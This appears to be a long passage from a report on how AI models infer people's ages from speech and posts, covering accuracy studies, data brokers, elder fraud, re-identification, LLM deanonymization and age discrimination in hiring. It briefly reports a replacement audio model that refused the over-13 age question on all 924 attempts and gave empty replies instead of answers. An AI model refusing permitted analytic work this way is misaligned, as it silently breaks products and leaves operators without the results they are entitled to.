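| 30 seconds, GPT-4o | 2.5% | 51.7% |
| 30 seconds, Nemotron | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| 6 seconds, Gemini | 15.5% | 73.6% |
| 6 seconds, GPT-4o | 42.5% | 12.0% |
| 6 seconds, Nemotron | 29.7% | 1.2% |

Given 30 seconds of a child's speech, Gemini and GPT-4o judged more than half of the transcripts to be from somebody over 13, but made that mistake much less often with the audio. Gemini also judged 29.7% of these transcripts to be from somebody over 18, compared with 1.5% of the recordings. Audio brought all three models' age estimates closer to the children's real ages, lowering them by 2.2 years for Gemini, 1.0 for GPT-4o and 7.0 for Nemotron.

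Nemotron's low error rates on transcripts are misleading. It answered "no" to the over-13 question almost every time, and "no" was always correct because every speaker was a child. Yet when asked for an age, it estimated 22.4 years on average for the speakers in the six-second transcripts. The GPT-4o result for six-second audio is also unreliable, because only 259 of 750 attempts produced a usable answer. Gemini gives the fairest comparison because it was the only one of the three for which the same model version handled both audio and text.

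Shorter transcripts made Gemini's estimates worse. Its average was 11.3 years from 30 seconds of text and 16.2 years from six seconds. A six-second transcript might contain 15 words, and if none of them is childish, there is little evidence that the speaker is a child.

Until about 2024, voice products built on LLMs converted speech to text and gave the LLM only the transcript, and Stewart and colleagues note that many still do. Without the recording, the LLM may well mistake a nine-year-old for a teenager or an adult.

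### Worse than always guessing seven

The audio results were better, but still not good. In another part of the study, Stewart and colleagues used six-second clips of 28 children aged 5 to 10. When the children read scripted lines, Gemini's estimates correlated with their true ages at 0.54, so the estimates did partly track age. But the mean absolute error (MAE) was 1.5 years, and guessing seven for every child would have given an MAE of 1.1.

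The children were so close in age that guessing the same age for every child was hard to beat, as it was for the five invented speakers aged 36 to 44. Gemini's estimates for individual children ran from 3.3 to 13.3 years, a wider range than their real ages covered. In an earlier experiment that Stewart and colleagues cite, human listeners who heard single syllables were off by about 1.8 years, but those speakers were aged 5 to 18, and a wider age range makes larger errors likely.

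A child who can repeat an age check until it gives the desired answer has a much better chance of passing than the error rate for a single attempt suggests. The researchers added background noise to the clips in several ways and asked Gemini the over-13 question 27 times for each child. It answered "yes" 6.1% of the time, but 19 of the 28 children (67.9%) got at least one "yes". If the answers had been independent, about 82% would have. The actual share was lower because Gemini made more mistakes on some children than on others. The 27 clips also differed in their noise, so this is not quite the same as one child trying again with the same recording.

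### When the model has the voice but goes by the words

An LLM that receives audio may still base its answer on what the speaker says. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) had four synthetic voices of older adults read lines written for a young child, and asked four live voice systems how old the speaker was. Human listeners judged the voices to be between 40 and 85 years old.

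OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 never gave an adult age in 40 attempts, and typically put the speaker at about five years old. Alibaba's two Qwen systems gave an adult age two and four times, and Google's Gemini Live did so 19 times. The voices were synthetic, there were only eight recordings, and the researchers chose the words to mislead, so the test does not measure how often this happens in ordinary speech. It does show that words can outweigh a voice whose age people find easy to judge.

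The study by Stewart and colleagues included the opposite case, children with young voices whose words often seemed older in a transcript. Adding the audio improved the estimates for these children, so the LLMs must have used the voice to some extent. How much weight they gave it probably varies with the model and with how strongly the words suggest an age. An audio model's estimate can therefore be based partly on the words, and a user can't easily tell when it is.

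### Three failures that set off no alarm

Stewart and colleagues also found three faults, but only because they were checking closely. None of the faults produced an error message or changed the format of the answers.

One fault was in the software library that sends audio to Gemini. Audio has to be converted into text characters before it is sent, and version 0.4.0 converted it twice, so Gemini received an unreadable string instead of a recording. It still gave confident age estimates for 70 of the 84 scripted clips, and described children aged 5 to 10 as having the resonant pitch of mature adults. The average estimate was 36.8 years, against a true average of 7.4. For one seven-year-old, the estimate was 48 with the faulty library and 7 with a later version. The team spent months testing other explanations, such as background noise and recording quality, before it found the fault by examining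 the data the library was sending.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o's audio version in May 2026, while the study was under way, and replaced it with a model called gpt-audio. The older model had refused the over-13 question on 94% of the scripted clips, and the new one refused it on all 924 attempts. When asked for an age, gpt-audio sometimes replied, but only to say that it was ready to help and to ask for the recording, which it had already been sent. The researchers could not establish whether the audio had reached it. A company that had tested its age check on the older model would have had no warning that the check had stopped working.

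The last fault was that some answers contradicted each other. In 264 of 8,340 pairs of answers (3.2%), a model answered that the speaker was over 18 but not over 13. Nemotron's answers also conflicted with its own age estimates. For six-second clips of children talking freely, it answered that the speaker was over 13 in 39.5% of clips but estimated an age over 13 in only 8.9%.

Combining the two questions removes many of these errors. Stewart and colleagues counted a speaker as over 13 only if the model answered "yes" and also gave an age of at least 13. The error rate on audio then fell below 3% in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test, but in the worst case 23.6% of the children still passed at least once in three attempts. The researchers had no adult speakers, so they could not measure how many adults the stricter rule would reject.

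The way a study treats refusals can change its results even more. GPT-4o judged children to be over 13 in 42.5% of its usable answers on the six-second recordings. That rate would be 14.7% if a product treated every missing answer as a child, and 80.1% if it treated every missing answer as an adult. An audio model's error rate therefore means little unless the study also explains how it counted refusals.

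## What can others do with an age a person never disclosed?

Errors like these matter more for some uses than for others. A company that checks a child's age needs the right answer for that child, but a firm that posts a million sales letters loses only the postage on each wrong guess. A rough estimate is enough to make a mailing list of older people more profitable, or to rule out most of the people who might have written an anonymous post. Courts and regulators have documented some of the resulting harms, researchers have shown that others are possible, and the rest are only feared. Even where the harm is certain, it is often unclear whether those responsible inferred the victims' ages or already had them on file.

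### Advertisers and data brokers

Data brokers collect and sell personal information, usually to buyers that the people on their lists have never dealt with. One broker, Datamasters, sold "Senior Lists" alongside lists of people with Alzheimer's disease, drug addiction and bladder incontinence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *California Shuts Down Health Data Resales By Unregistered Brokers*. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Order of Decision* (2025), which took effect on 30 December 2025, required Datamasters to pay a $45,000 fine, stop selling Californians' personal information and delete what it already held.

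The sale of these lists is documented, but harm to the people on them is not. *Marketing Firm Fined for Selling Health Data* (Carmichael Times, 2026) reports that Michael Macko, the agency's head of enforcement, warned that buyers could use the Alzheimer's lists for more than advertising, and that lists of seniors carry the same risks. It is also unclear where Datamasters got the ages. It sold lists based on "perceived race" too, so somebody had probably inferred race, but the ages could have come from public records, customer forms or a model.

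Some brokers sell inferences about people. In September 2026 CalPrivacy (2026), the same agency under its short name, announced a $36,400 fine against SalesIntel Research for registering late as a data broker. The company offers inferences about people's career changes, along with more than 200 million professional contacts. A broker that can infer a career change could probably estimate an age too, but the case contains no evidence that SalesIntel did.

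Advertising by age is often harmless, as when a 52-year-old sees an advertisement for reading glasses. An inferred age can do more damage when an employer or lender uses it to reject someone, or when a fraudster buys a list of people and their inferred ages to find victims.

### Companies that look for older victims

The best-documented harm is the targeting of older people. In March 2022 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined five companies a total of £405,000 for more than 750,000 marketing calls (IAPP, *ICO announces 405K GBP in telemarketing fines*, 2022). The companies had bought marketing lists, asking specifically for homeowners aged 60 or over with landlines (ICO, 2022). They sold insurance and servicing for household appliances, often knowing that the customers did not need it, and some people lost thousands of pounds. Many of the complaints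 concerned vulnerable people, some of whom had dementia.

The fines did not end the practice. ICO (2023) announced another £590,000 in fines for five companies that had made 1.9 million such calls. This brought the total since October 2021 to £1.45 million in fines for 16 companies.

In the 2022 case the companies clearly used age to choose whom to call, but it is unclear from the ICO's account whether the list sellers had recorded those ages or estimated them. The other two criteria, owning a home and having a landline, are also signs of age, so a list based only on those would have reached many of the same people.

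Epsilon, one of the world's largest marketing companies, held data on 100 million American households and used algorithms to predict who would respond to a given mailing. From 2008 to 2017, staff in one of its units knowingly sold these predictions to fraudsters, who used them to choose whom to send letters promising large prizes or personal astrological services in return for a fee. According to the Department of Justice's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*, Epsilon admitted in 2021 that it had sold more than 30 million consumers' data in this way, and that the frauds had disproportionately affected older and vulnerable people. Yuma News Now's *Justice Department Files Cases Against Marketing Company and Executives* reports that a second company, KBM Group, also reached an agreement with prosecutors.

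The Department of Justice's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data* reports that one client bought nearly 100 lists and used them to take more than $23.7 million from over 218,000 people, an average of about $109 each. More than 12,000 of them fell for the client's letters over 20 times each. The court sentenced one Epsilon employee to ten years in prison and another to four. By then, more than 200,000 victims had received $122 million in compensation.

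Epsilon's model predicted whether people would respond, not how old they were. Older people probably ended up on the lists because similar people had paid before. A broker can therefore supply fraudsters with lists full of older people without recording or estimating anyone's age, so a ban on age inference would not have stopped these sales.

### Adults looking for children

Many parents fear that an adult could use age inference to find children online. Accounts can be sorted this way, at least roughly, since a model that Chamberlain's team trained on follow lists identified most of the under-18s in its test. A chatbot that draws out its users' ages raises the same worry, though Staab and colleagues tested this only on simulated people.

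There is much less evidence that anyone has used age inference to find children. None of the enforcement cases above involved people looking for them. An adult trying to find children may also have little need for a model, because many children state their age, mention their school or use services made for children. Online abuse of children is real, but the role of age inference in it is still speculative. A platform's list of accounts it believes belong to children would pose a different danger, because a thief or corrupt employee could take the whole list at once.

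### Age as a piece of identity

An age can also help to identify someone. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated that 87% of Americans had a unique combination of birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code (postcode).

Sweeney counted the possible combinations. For people aged 19 to 24, there are 365 birthdays, six years of age and two sexes, or 4,380 combinations. If a ZIP code had no more than 4,380 residents of those ages, she counted all of them as likely to be unique. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, estimated how many people would share each combination and got a lower figure, 61% for the same 1990 census and 63% for the 2000 census. He could not explain the difference, though he suspected that the 1990 tables gave ages too coarsely. Sweeney's counting rule may account for much of it. In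 a ZIP code with exactly 4,380 residents of those ages, the rule counts everyone as likely to be unique, but if their birthdays, ages and sexes were random, only about 37% would have a combination to themselves.

The two sets of estimates agree that the result depends on knowing the exact date:

| What is known besides sex and ZIP code | Unique in 1990 (Sweeney's estimate) | Unique in 2000 (Golle's estimate) |
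|---|---|---|
| Full date of birth | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| Month and year of birth | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| Year of birth | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| Age within a two-year range | 0.01% | – |

Putting a name to a unique record requires a second list that contains both the name and the same details. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. It gave each voter's name, address, sex and date of birth. Her earliest example of re-identification, according to Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?*, was the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of the state. The method also worked on volunteers who had shared their DNA with a research project. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that about 579 of the 1,130 profiles included a ZIP code, sex and birth date, and that Sweeney's team named 241 of those people, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of the names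 were right, if nicknames counted.

An inferred age is much less precise than a birth date. Most of the models in earlier sections miss by several years, so their estimates are less useful for identifying someone than even the data in the bottom row of the table. Golle found that the typical American under 50 is one of about 200 people with the same sex, ZIP code and year of birth. An estimate that could be wrong by five years either way would leave about ten times as many candidates.

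Other details can quickly shrink that group. If one in 50 of the 200 people is a nurse, four are left, and a mention of twins or a marathon may single out the writer. Golle also found that people become progressively easier to single out after 50, because fewer others match their details. Models tend to estimate older people's ages least accurately, but an older person whose age does become known is easier to identify.

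### Linking accounts with LLMs

Combining small details to identify someone used to take an investigator hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs could do it. The study used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, the researchers gave an LLM a summary of each user's posts and let it search the web. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

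They then tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When set so that 99% of its proposed matches were correct, the system found 45% of the true matches. An older method that compares lists of attributes, such as employers and cities, found 0.1%.

People who post more are easier to link across accounts. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets, as if each person had two accounts. With 90% of its proposed matches correct, the system linked 3% of the users who mentioned only one film in both sets and 48% of those who mentioned ten or more.

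These tests probably make linking look easier than it is, because people who put a LinkedIn address on their forum profile are not trying to hide and may post more revealing details than people who are. For ethical reasons, Lermen and colleagues did not try to unmask pseudonymous forum users. They did run the system on interviews with 33 scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published with some details removed. They judged that it named nine of the scientists correctly, but had no list of the real names to check against.

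Lermen and colleagues did not measure how much age contributed to identifying people. They left demographic details in the summaries, but in the LinkedIn tests a person's employers and schools were probably much stronger clues. Their results show that LLMs can identify people using an age together with many other facts, but not that an inferred age is enough on its own.

### Harassers and states

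Harassers would also want to link accounts. Lermen and colleagues list stalking and the publication of private details among the harms their method could lead to. Their tests show that linking accounts is technically possible, but they report no case of a harasser doing it. Age would matter mostly when the target is anonymous, since a former partner or classmate already knows the victim's age.

Scammers could also use such profiles. Lermen and colleagues cite an experiment in which LLMs gathered public information about people and wrote deceptive emails to them. Recipients clicked the links about as often as links in emails written by human experts. The Epsilon letters were mass mailings, but this experiment shows that fraud can also be tailored to individuals.

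Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could link the anonymous accounts of dissidents, journalists and activists to their real names. A government generally has its citizens' birth dates on file, so it would gain little by inferring the age of someone it can already name. An age estimate would be more useful for narrowing down who runs an anonymous account, though this use is also hypothetical.

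The shortage of documented cases is weak evidence that these harms do not happen, because victims may never learn how somebody found them and few researchers have been looking. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorisation of training data or protecting conversations from direct leaks. The remaining 8% covered inference of personal traits and two other subjects.

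### Are public posts fair game?

Defenders of age inference can argue that the writer chose to publish, that anyone may read a public post, and that readers guess one another's ages all the time. A model that does the same uses only what was already visible. Forbidding people from drawing conclusions from public text would also be hard without hampering journalism and research. On this view, the law should punish wrongful uses of an inferred age, such as fraud, rather than the inference itself.

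People who post in public have agreed to let others read their posts, but not to be profiled. A reader might see one post about a school reunion and forget it, while a model can combine that post with ten years of others, for every user of a forum, for a few cents each. Most people do not foresee what a model can infer from harmless remarks, so they can hardly have accepted those inferences by posting.

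People don't choose to reveal some of the evidence of their age. Friends post birthday messages, and a voice carries signs of age whatever the speaker talks about. The argument that the person chose to publish the information is weakest in these cases.

Even if everybody knew that models can infer age from posts, people could refuse only by not posting or by leaving out the details that make a post worth reading. Lermen and colleagues similarly note that the text that identifies people is also what makes online communities valuable. The lack of a better way to refuse weakens an argument the defender could make, that expectations change and anyone who keeps posting has accepted the inference.

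Asking for permission is not enough if people barely notice giving it. Mireshghallah and Li found in 2025 that clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer from Anthropic's chatbot allowed the company to keep the conversation for up to ten years. Someone who clicks has formally agreed to this, but probably thinks they are only rating an answer.

### What people did when shown their own profile

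In *The Neighborhood* (2026), Yu, Simón and Wilson paid participants to try what appeared to be a new social network. An LLM had invented the other users and wrote their replies. Participants created a profile and spent at least five minutes posting, commenting, liking and following. The researchers explained only afterwards that an AI model could infer personal traits from this activity, and offered to show each participant what it would infer about them. Refusing did not affect their pay.

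Of the 262 people in the final sample, 44 (about one in six) refused a profile, even though they had willingly used the network and the researchers had promised not to share the profile without permission. This supports the view that the two kinds of consent are separate, and Yu and colleagues treated them that way by asking for permission again. But some people may have refused only to finish sooner, since the pay was the same either way.

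The other 218 agreed, but that is weak support for the claim that posts are fair game, because they agreed to something much milder than what a broker does. They knew about the profile in advance, could refuse, and saw the result themselves. Curiosity alone would explain why many of them agreed.

Some participants were impressed or pleased by correct guesses, and others were "freaked out". Several were happy that the model had underestimated their age. Afterwards, 56.7% of participants said they expected to think more carefully about what they do online. Most had already described themselves as very protective of their data, so for many of them the demonstration seems to have changed their idea of what their behaviour reveals. Yu and colleagues did not follow up to check whether anyone's behaviour changed, and people who have just seen a privacy demonstration may give the answer they think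 the researchers want.

### How good were the profiles?

GPT-4o generated the profiles. Before the experiment, Yu and colleagues had compared it with RoBERTa, a smaller language model that they trained on Reddit posts labelled with the writer's age or sex. Each model had to infer the writer's age group from a single post, choosing from under 19, 19–26, 27–45, 46–65, and 66 or over.

| Model and test | Age right | Sex right |
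|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained, on about 700 Reddit posts | 66% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training, on 100 Reddit posts | 41% | 76% |
| GPT-4o, on the participants' activity | 43% | 78% |

The trained model scored 25 points higher on age, but the two sets of posts differed, and 100 posts is a small test. The researchers still chose GPT-4o because it could infer any trait they asked for and explain its reasoning. Its wrong answers on age were also often closer to the right group.

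The 43% accuracy in the main experiment is hard to interpret because Yu and colleagues give no baseline and do not explain how they scored the guesses. If they used the ten-year groups in which they report participants' ages, the model did slightly better than always answering "25 to 34", which would have been right for 37% of people. If they reused the five groups from the first test, it did somewhat worse than always answering "27 to 45", which would have been right for about half. The model tended to guess too young.

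The model did much better on sex, where always guessing the same answer would have been right for only about half the participants. But its input also included each person's username, display name and short biography. A first name often reveals a person's sex, so the model may have got some answers right without inferring anything from behaviour.

Participants who were more active on the network gave slightly higher accuracy ratings, but the correlation was only 0.093. They also spent five minutes on an unfamiliar network, whereas a real platform holds years of posts. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to what a platform could infer about its long-standing users.

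Training a classifier requires posts from people whose ages are known, which platforms and large brokers are much more likely to have than a lone harasser. A harasser can use a general chatbot within minutes, but on this evidence it would guess age less accurately than a trained classifier.

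## How can inferred age lead to discrimination?

An employer who infers from a covering letter that an applicant is 58 can reject them because of it, and the applicant may never find out why. The rejection harms the applicant whether or not the inferred age is correct. A model may also misjudge age more often for some groups, such as people writing in a second language, and so harm them more. More accurate models would reduce the harm from wrong guesses but make it easier to exclude people by age on purpose.

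### Three kinds of discrimination in one hiring model

Suppose a company deletes dates of birth from its job applications and trains a model to score covering letters. The model gives high scores to letters that resemble those of people the company has hired, most of whom were under 35.

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating people worse because of a protected trait such as age. A company would be doing this if it used a model to estimate each applicant's age from their writing and rejected everyone estimated to be over 50. The main US law against age discrimination at work, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA), protects people aged 40 or over. A 35-year-old whom the model estimated to be 55 would be rejected for seeming old but might have no claim under the ADEA.

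A practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but disadvantages one group much more than others, whatever the company intended. Suppose a scoring model passes 200 of 500 younger applicants (40%) and 100 of 500 applicants over 40 (20%). According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), to win in court an applicant has to show a significant disparity, identify the practice at issue, and show that it caused the disparity. The employer may still have a defence. Pauline Kim, a law professor, told ProPublica that the ADEA lets employers use reasonable factors closely linked to age, such as cost, as long as they don't use age itself.

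Proxy discrimination means basing a decision on something that stands in for the protected trait. The scoring model might mark down letters that mention shorthand or "thirty years in the trade", because few of the company's past recruits wrote such things. One check is whether, among applicants of the same age, those who mention shorthand do the job as well as those who don't. If they do, the word was useful to the model only as a sign of age. A manager who chose to mark down the word in order to keep older people out would be discriminating directly, even though the rule looks neutral. If the model learned to do so in training and nobody noticed, the applicant's most likely claim is disparate impact.

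A hiring model can sort people partly by age without calculating anyone's age. It can give weights to words, as the Facebook age lexicon does, but add them up to a hiring score instead of an age. An investigator who searched the system for age estimates would find none.

### Job advertisements that older people never saw

In December 2017 ProPublica and The New York Times reported that dozens of large American employers had shown job advertisements on Facebook only to people of certain ages. Verizon advertised for financial analysts to users aged 25 to 36, UPS for part-time package handlers to those aged 18 to 24, and State Farm for recruits to those aged 19 to 35. Readers had sent in the advertisements for a project on political advertising, and many carried a note from Facebook explaining why the user was seeing them. ProPublica also bought job advertisements on Google and LinkedIn that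 excluded people over 40, and both sites approved them instantly. LinkedIn changed its system after the reporters contacted it.

Facebook replied that targeting by age was an accepted recruitment practice when used responsibly. Several employers compared it to advertising in a magazine for teenagers or retired people. But anyone can buy a magazine and see its advertisements, while people outside an online audience don't learn what they missed. Mark Edelstein, a 58-year-old marketing strategist in St. Louis, never saw an advertisement for a social media director that the software company HubSpot had limited to people aged 27 to 40. He told reporters he would have applied. HubSpot said that the age limit was a mistake and that it had also posted the job on other sites.

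Goldman Sachs showed an advertisement for junior analysts only to people aged 18 to 64. Its defence was that about a quarter of the people who clicked on its untargeted advertisements were 65 or over, and almost none of them applied. On Kim's account, the ADEA allows this kind of argument from cost, but it doesn't allow employers to filter by age itself, as Goldman did.

The Communications Workers of America, a trade union, sued on 20 December 2017 over employers targeting job advertisements by age. Fortune's *Several U.S. Employers Are Being Accused of Age Discrimination* (2017) names T-Mobile, Amazon and Cox among the companies accused, and reports that some advertisements went only to people younger than 38.

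In March 2019 Facebook settled five legal actions that civil rights groups, workers and others had brought since 2016. The American Civil Liberties Union published the parties' joint statement (ACLU, 2019). Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, sex or postcode, and paid about $5 million towards the plaintiffs' legal fees and other costs.

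The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) found "reasonable cause" to believe that seven employers, including Capital One and the car rental company Enterprise, had broken the law by hiding job advertisements from older people. The advertisements dated from 2018 or earlier, according to CNN (2019). Three of the employers had also excluded women. ACLU's *In Historic Decision on Digital Bias, EEOC Finds Employers Violated Federal Law* reports that these were the first rulings on 66 similar complaints, and that the EEOC invited the two sides to settle. These findings are the agency's own conclusions, so they carry less weight than a court judgment.

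All of this shows that people missed job ads because of their age, but not that their age was inferred. Facebook asks new users for their date of birth, so the filters probably worked mostly on declared ages. ProPublica's *Facebook Is Letting Job Advertisers Target Only Men* describes the company's targeting in general as using both what users provide and what it deduces from their web activity. Neither the reporting nor the EEOC's announced findings establish whether the ages were declared or inferred.

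The cases do show that some employers will target advertisements by age when a platform lets them. The same filter would also work on estimated ages. It would then show Verizon's advertisement to a 45-year-old whom a model estimated at 33 and hide it from a 33-year-old estimated at 45.

### Mobley v. Workday

In the most closely watched case about hiring software, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose programs employers use to handle job applications, in February 2023. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software from 2017 onwards and was unsuccessful every time. He claimed that the company's AI tools put applicants at a disadvantage because of age, race and disability. One of these tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good",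 "fair" or "low".

Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The age claim therefore depends on disparate impact. On 16 May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let it proceed as a collective action, which applicants aged 40 or over could choose to join if they had been rejected. At that stage the plaintiff, Mobley, needed only plausible allegations, and the direct result was permission to notify other applicants. Workday argued that nobody could belong to the group because its software doesn't recommend anyone. Lin answered that the claim was about the software taking part in the decision, and that it could do so without being able to reject anyone by itself.

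Courts disagree about whether the ADEA's disparate-impact rule covers job applicants. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held that it covers only existing employees. HR Dive (2026) reports that on 6 March 2026 Lin ruled for the applicants, partly because the EEOC has long read the Act that way. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, but a higher court could still overturn her ruling later. If it did, applicants like Mobley would have to prove intent, which is hard when nobody set up the model to consider age.

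Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* explains that an executive order of 23 April 2025 directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. This makes private lawsuits more important.

Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* describes a proxy discrimination claim in the case, in which one applicant argues that hiring tools can treat medical leave, or a work history that suggests treatment and recovery, as a sign of illness. On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed that claim to proceed. The plaintiffs make a similar argument about race, because Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution. A graduation year or the length of a career would be a similar proxy for age, since anyone can use either to estimate it.

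Workday told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify" traits such as age. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer a claim of disparate impact, which depends on which applicants get through. But it would make the case poor evidence about age inference. To win, the plaintiffs must show that software reading CVs disadvantaged older people, but not that it estimated anyone's age. Their claim also doesn't concern posts or voice.

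A separate Californian case, against Eightfold AI, comes closer to the use of social-media posts, though HR Dive doesn't describe it as an age case. According to HR Dive, the plaintiffs claim that the company ranked candidates using personal information it had collected from unverified outside sources without the candidates' knowledge.

More than 15,000 people had joined the age claim against Workday by November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November the company asked Judge Lin to break up the group, arguing there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of them. Workday also opposed the plaintiffs' September request to sue on behalf of much larger classes of applicants. A hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools disadvantage older applicants.

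### Rejections as evidence

Both sides have cited rejections, but these prove little. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that more than 356 million applications were made through the software in 2024 and that there were more than 27 million job offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had the same chance, around one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. But chances vary widely with qualifications and the jobs people choose, and Workday handles so many applications that long runs of rejections must be common. Mobley's record could therefore have arisen with or without bias by age, race or disability.

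Workday's comparison is weak for a different reason. The company points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. But people join a lawsuit like this because employers keep rejecting them, so they would report rejections from both kinds of employer whether or not the features were biased.

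A convincing test would compare the pass rates of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, with and without the tool. This requires knowing every applicant's age. Workday argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the company had to hand over doesn't include it. An employer that never records ages can believe it doesn't discriminate by age, but has no way to check.

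An auditor could fill the gap by inferring the ages, but errors would blur the result. Take the invented company that passes 40% of its younger applicants and 20% of its older ones, in two groups of equal size. Suppose the auditor's model puts 80% of each group on the right side of 40, and its mistakes have nothing to do with who passes. The measured pass rates are then

inferred under 40: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%

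inferred 40 or over: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%

The real gap is 20 points, but the auditor finds 12. With a model that is right only 60% of the time, the auditor would find 4 points, which could easily be mistaken for chance. In practice, the model's mistakes may be related to who passes. Older applicants who write like younger ones may pass more often and also be misclassified as younger, which would widen the measured gap again.

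### Chatbots that pick up an age in passing

An LLM can respond to signs of age even when nobody asks it to estimate age. The kinds of details that let GPT-4 guess Reddit users' ages also appear in requests for career advice and in job applications that recruiters ask a chatbot to summarise.

Researchers can use paired prompts to test whether a model discriminates by age. They write a job application, make a copy that differs only in a sign of age, and submit both to the model many times. If the model recommends an interview for one version more often, and the difference is too large to be chance, the sign of age caused it.

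It is hard to find a sign that changes only the apparent age. Moving an applicant's first job from 2014 to 1989 also adds 25 years of experience, which an employer may reasonably value. Not every difference in treatment is unfair, either. A 75-year-old who asks how to take up running may be better off with different advice than a 20-year-old would get.

Lee cites a 2026 paper by Islam which found that LLMs frame persuasive messages differently depending on the demographic group they are addressing. In Lee's own experiment, several models mistook a teenager's formal style for maturity, but the experiment did not test what models do with such guesses. Together, these findings make it plausible that models treat people unequally based on inferred age, including when the inference is wrong. They don't show how often this happens or how much it matters to the person asking.

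### Whose ages do models get wrong?

Researchers have measured larger age-estimation errors for older writers. One voice model made larger errors for young children, and another for women. Errors could also vary with language background, dialect and disability, but an overall score can easily hide these differences.

Suppose a model puts 10% of native speakers in the wrong age group and 30% of second-language speakers, who make up 5% of users. The overall error rate is

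0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 30% = 11%

Second-language speakers are three times as likely as native speakers to get the wrong result, yet their higher error rate makes the score only one point worse.

Lee cites two audits that found uneven errors in related tasks, though neither measured errors in estimating age. Berman and colleagues (2025) asked eleven models who had said a quotation. Accuracy differed widely by race and gender, mainly when the models had to work from indirect evidence instead of recalling the answer. Inferring age from a post also depends on indirect evidence, so similar gaps could appear there. Wyss and Overdorf (2025) tested programs that identify who wrote social-media posts. They found no measurable bias when the real author was among the candidates. When they removed the real author, the programs tended to pick somebody from the same demographic group, so people who resembled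 the author were most at risk of a false accusation.

For second-language writers, the errors could go either way. Someone who learned English from textbooks may write formally, which would make them seem older, but may also use short, common words, which would make them seem younger. Speakers of minority dialects face a more predictable risk. A model that has learned to treat non-standard spelling as a sign of youth could mistake a 50-year-old's dialect for a teenager's slang. These are predictions from how the models work, and measurements are needed to show whether the errors occur and how large they are.

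The evidence from speech is better but still indirect. Herron and colleagues cite several studies in which speech-recognition programs made more mistakes with non-native speakers, speakers of non-standard dialects, and the very young and very old. A product that transcribes speech before estimating age will carry those mistakes into its estimate. For example, if the program garbles a speaker's mention of her grandchildren, the product loses the best clue to her age.

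The embeddings inside speech networks contain information about dialect and native language as well as age. Training the networks to transcribe words weakens the age information in their later layers, but Herron and colleagues found that it leaves the information about dialect and native language largely intact. They suggest that the layers keep whatever helps with transcription, such as where a speaker pauses or which sounds they use for a given spelling. An age model built on those layers would have strong evidence of accent but weak evidence of age. If the older people in its training data included more immigrants, it could learn to treat a foreign accent as a sign of age.

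Some methods for making speech recognition fairer may do little about its widest gaps, which are by dialect and native-speaker status. Herron and colleagues tried training networks to keep information about who is speaking, and training them to discard it. Both methods mainly changed the information the networks held about age and sex, and had less effect on dialect and native-speaker status.

Disabled people may fare worst with voice models, which can mistake impaired speech for an older person's. Cerebral palsy or a stroke can make a 25-year-old's speech slower and less steady. In text, a writer with dyslexia may misspell words in ways that look childish.

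Researchers could measure some of these gaps with existing recordings. One of the datasets that Herron and colleagues used, made by the speaker company Sonos, contains short voice commands from 1,038 people. It labels each person by age group, from 9–16 to 55–100, and as either a speaker of one of six American regional dialects or a native speaker of Spanish or an Asian language. Running an age model on these recordings and counting the errors for each group would take modest work. Herron and colleagues instead measured how well age and dialect could each be detected across all the speakers. Neither of their two datasets has labels for disability, so testing age models on disabled speakers would require other recordings.

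## Should platforms infer users' ages to protect children?

Some social networks and chatbots infer age to protect children who have given a false date of birth, by closing their accounts or filtering what they see. These children may benefit from being identified, unlike a job applicant whom an employer rejects for seeming old. But a platform can only find the children by examining adults too, and it will misclassify some adults and some children.

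### Why platforms don't rely on the date of birth

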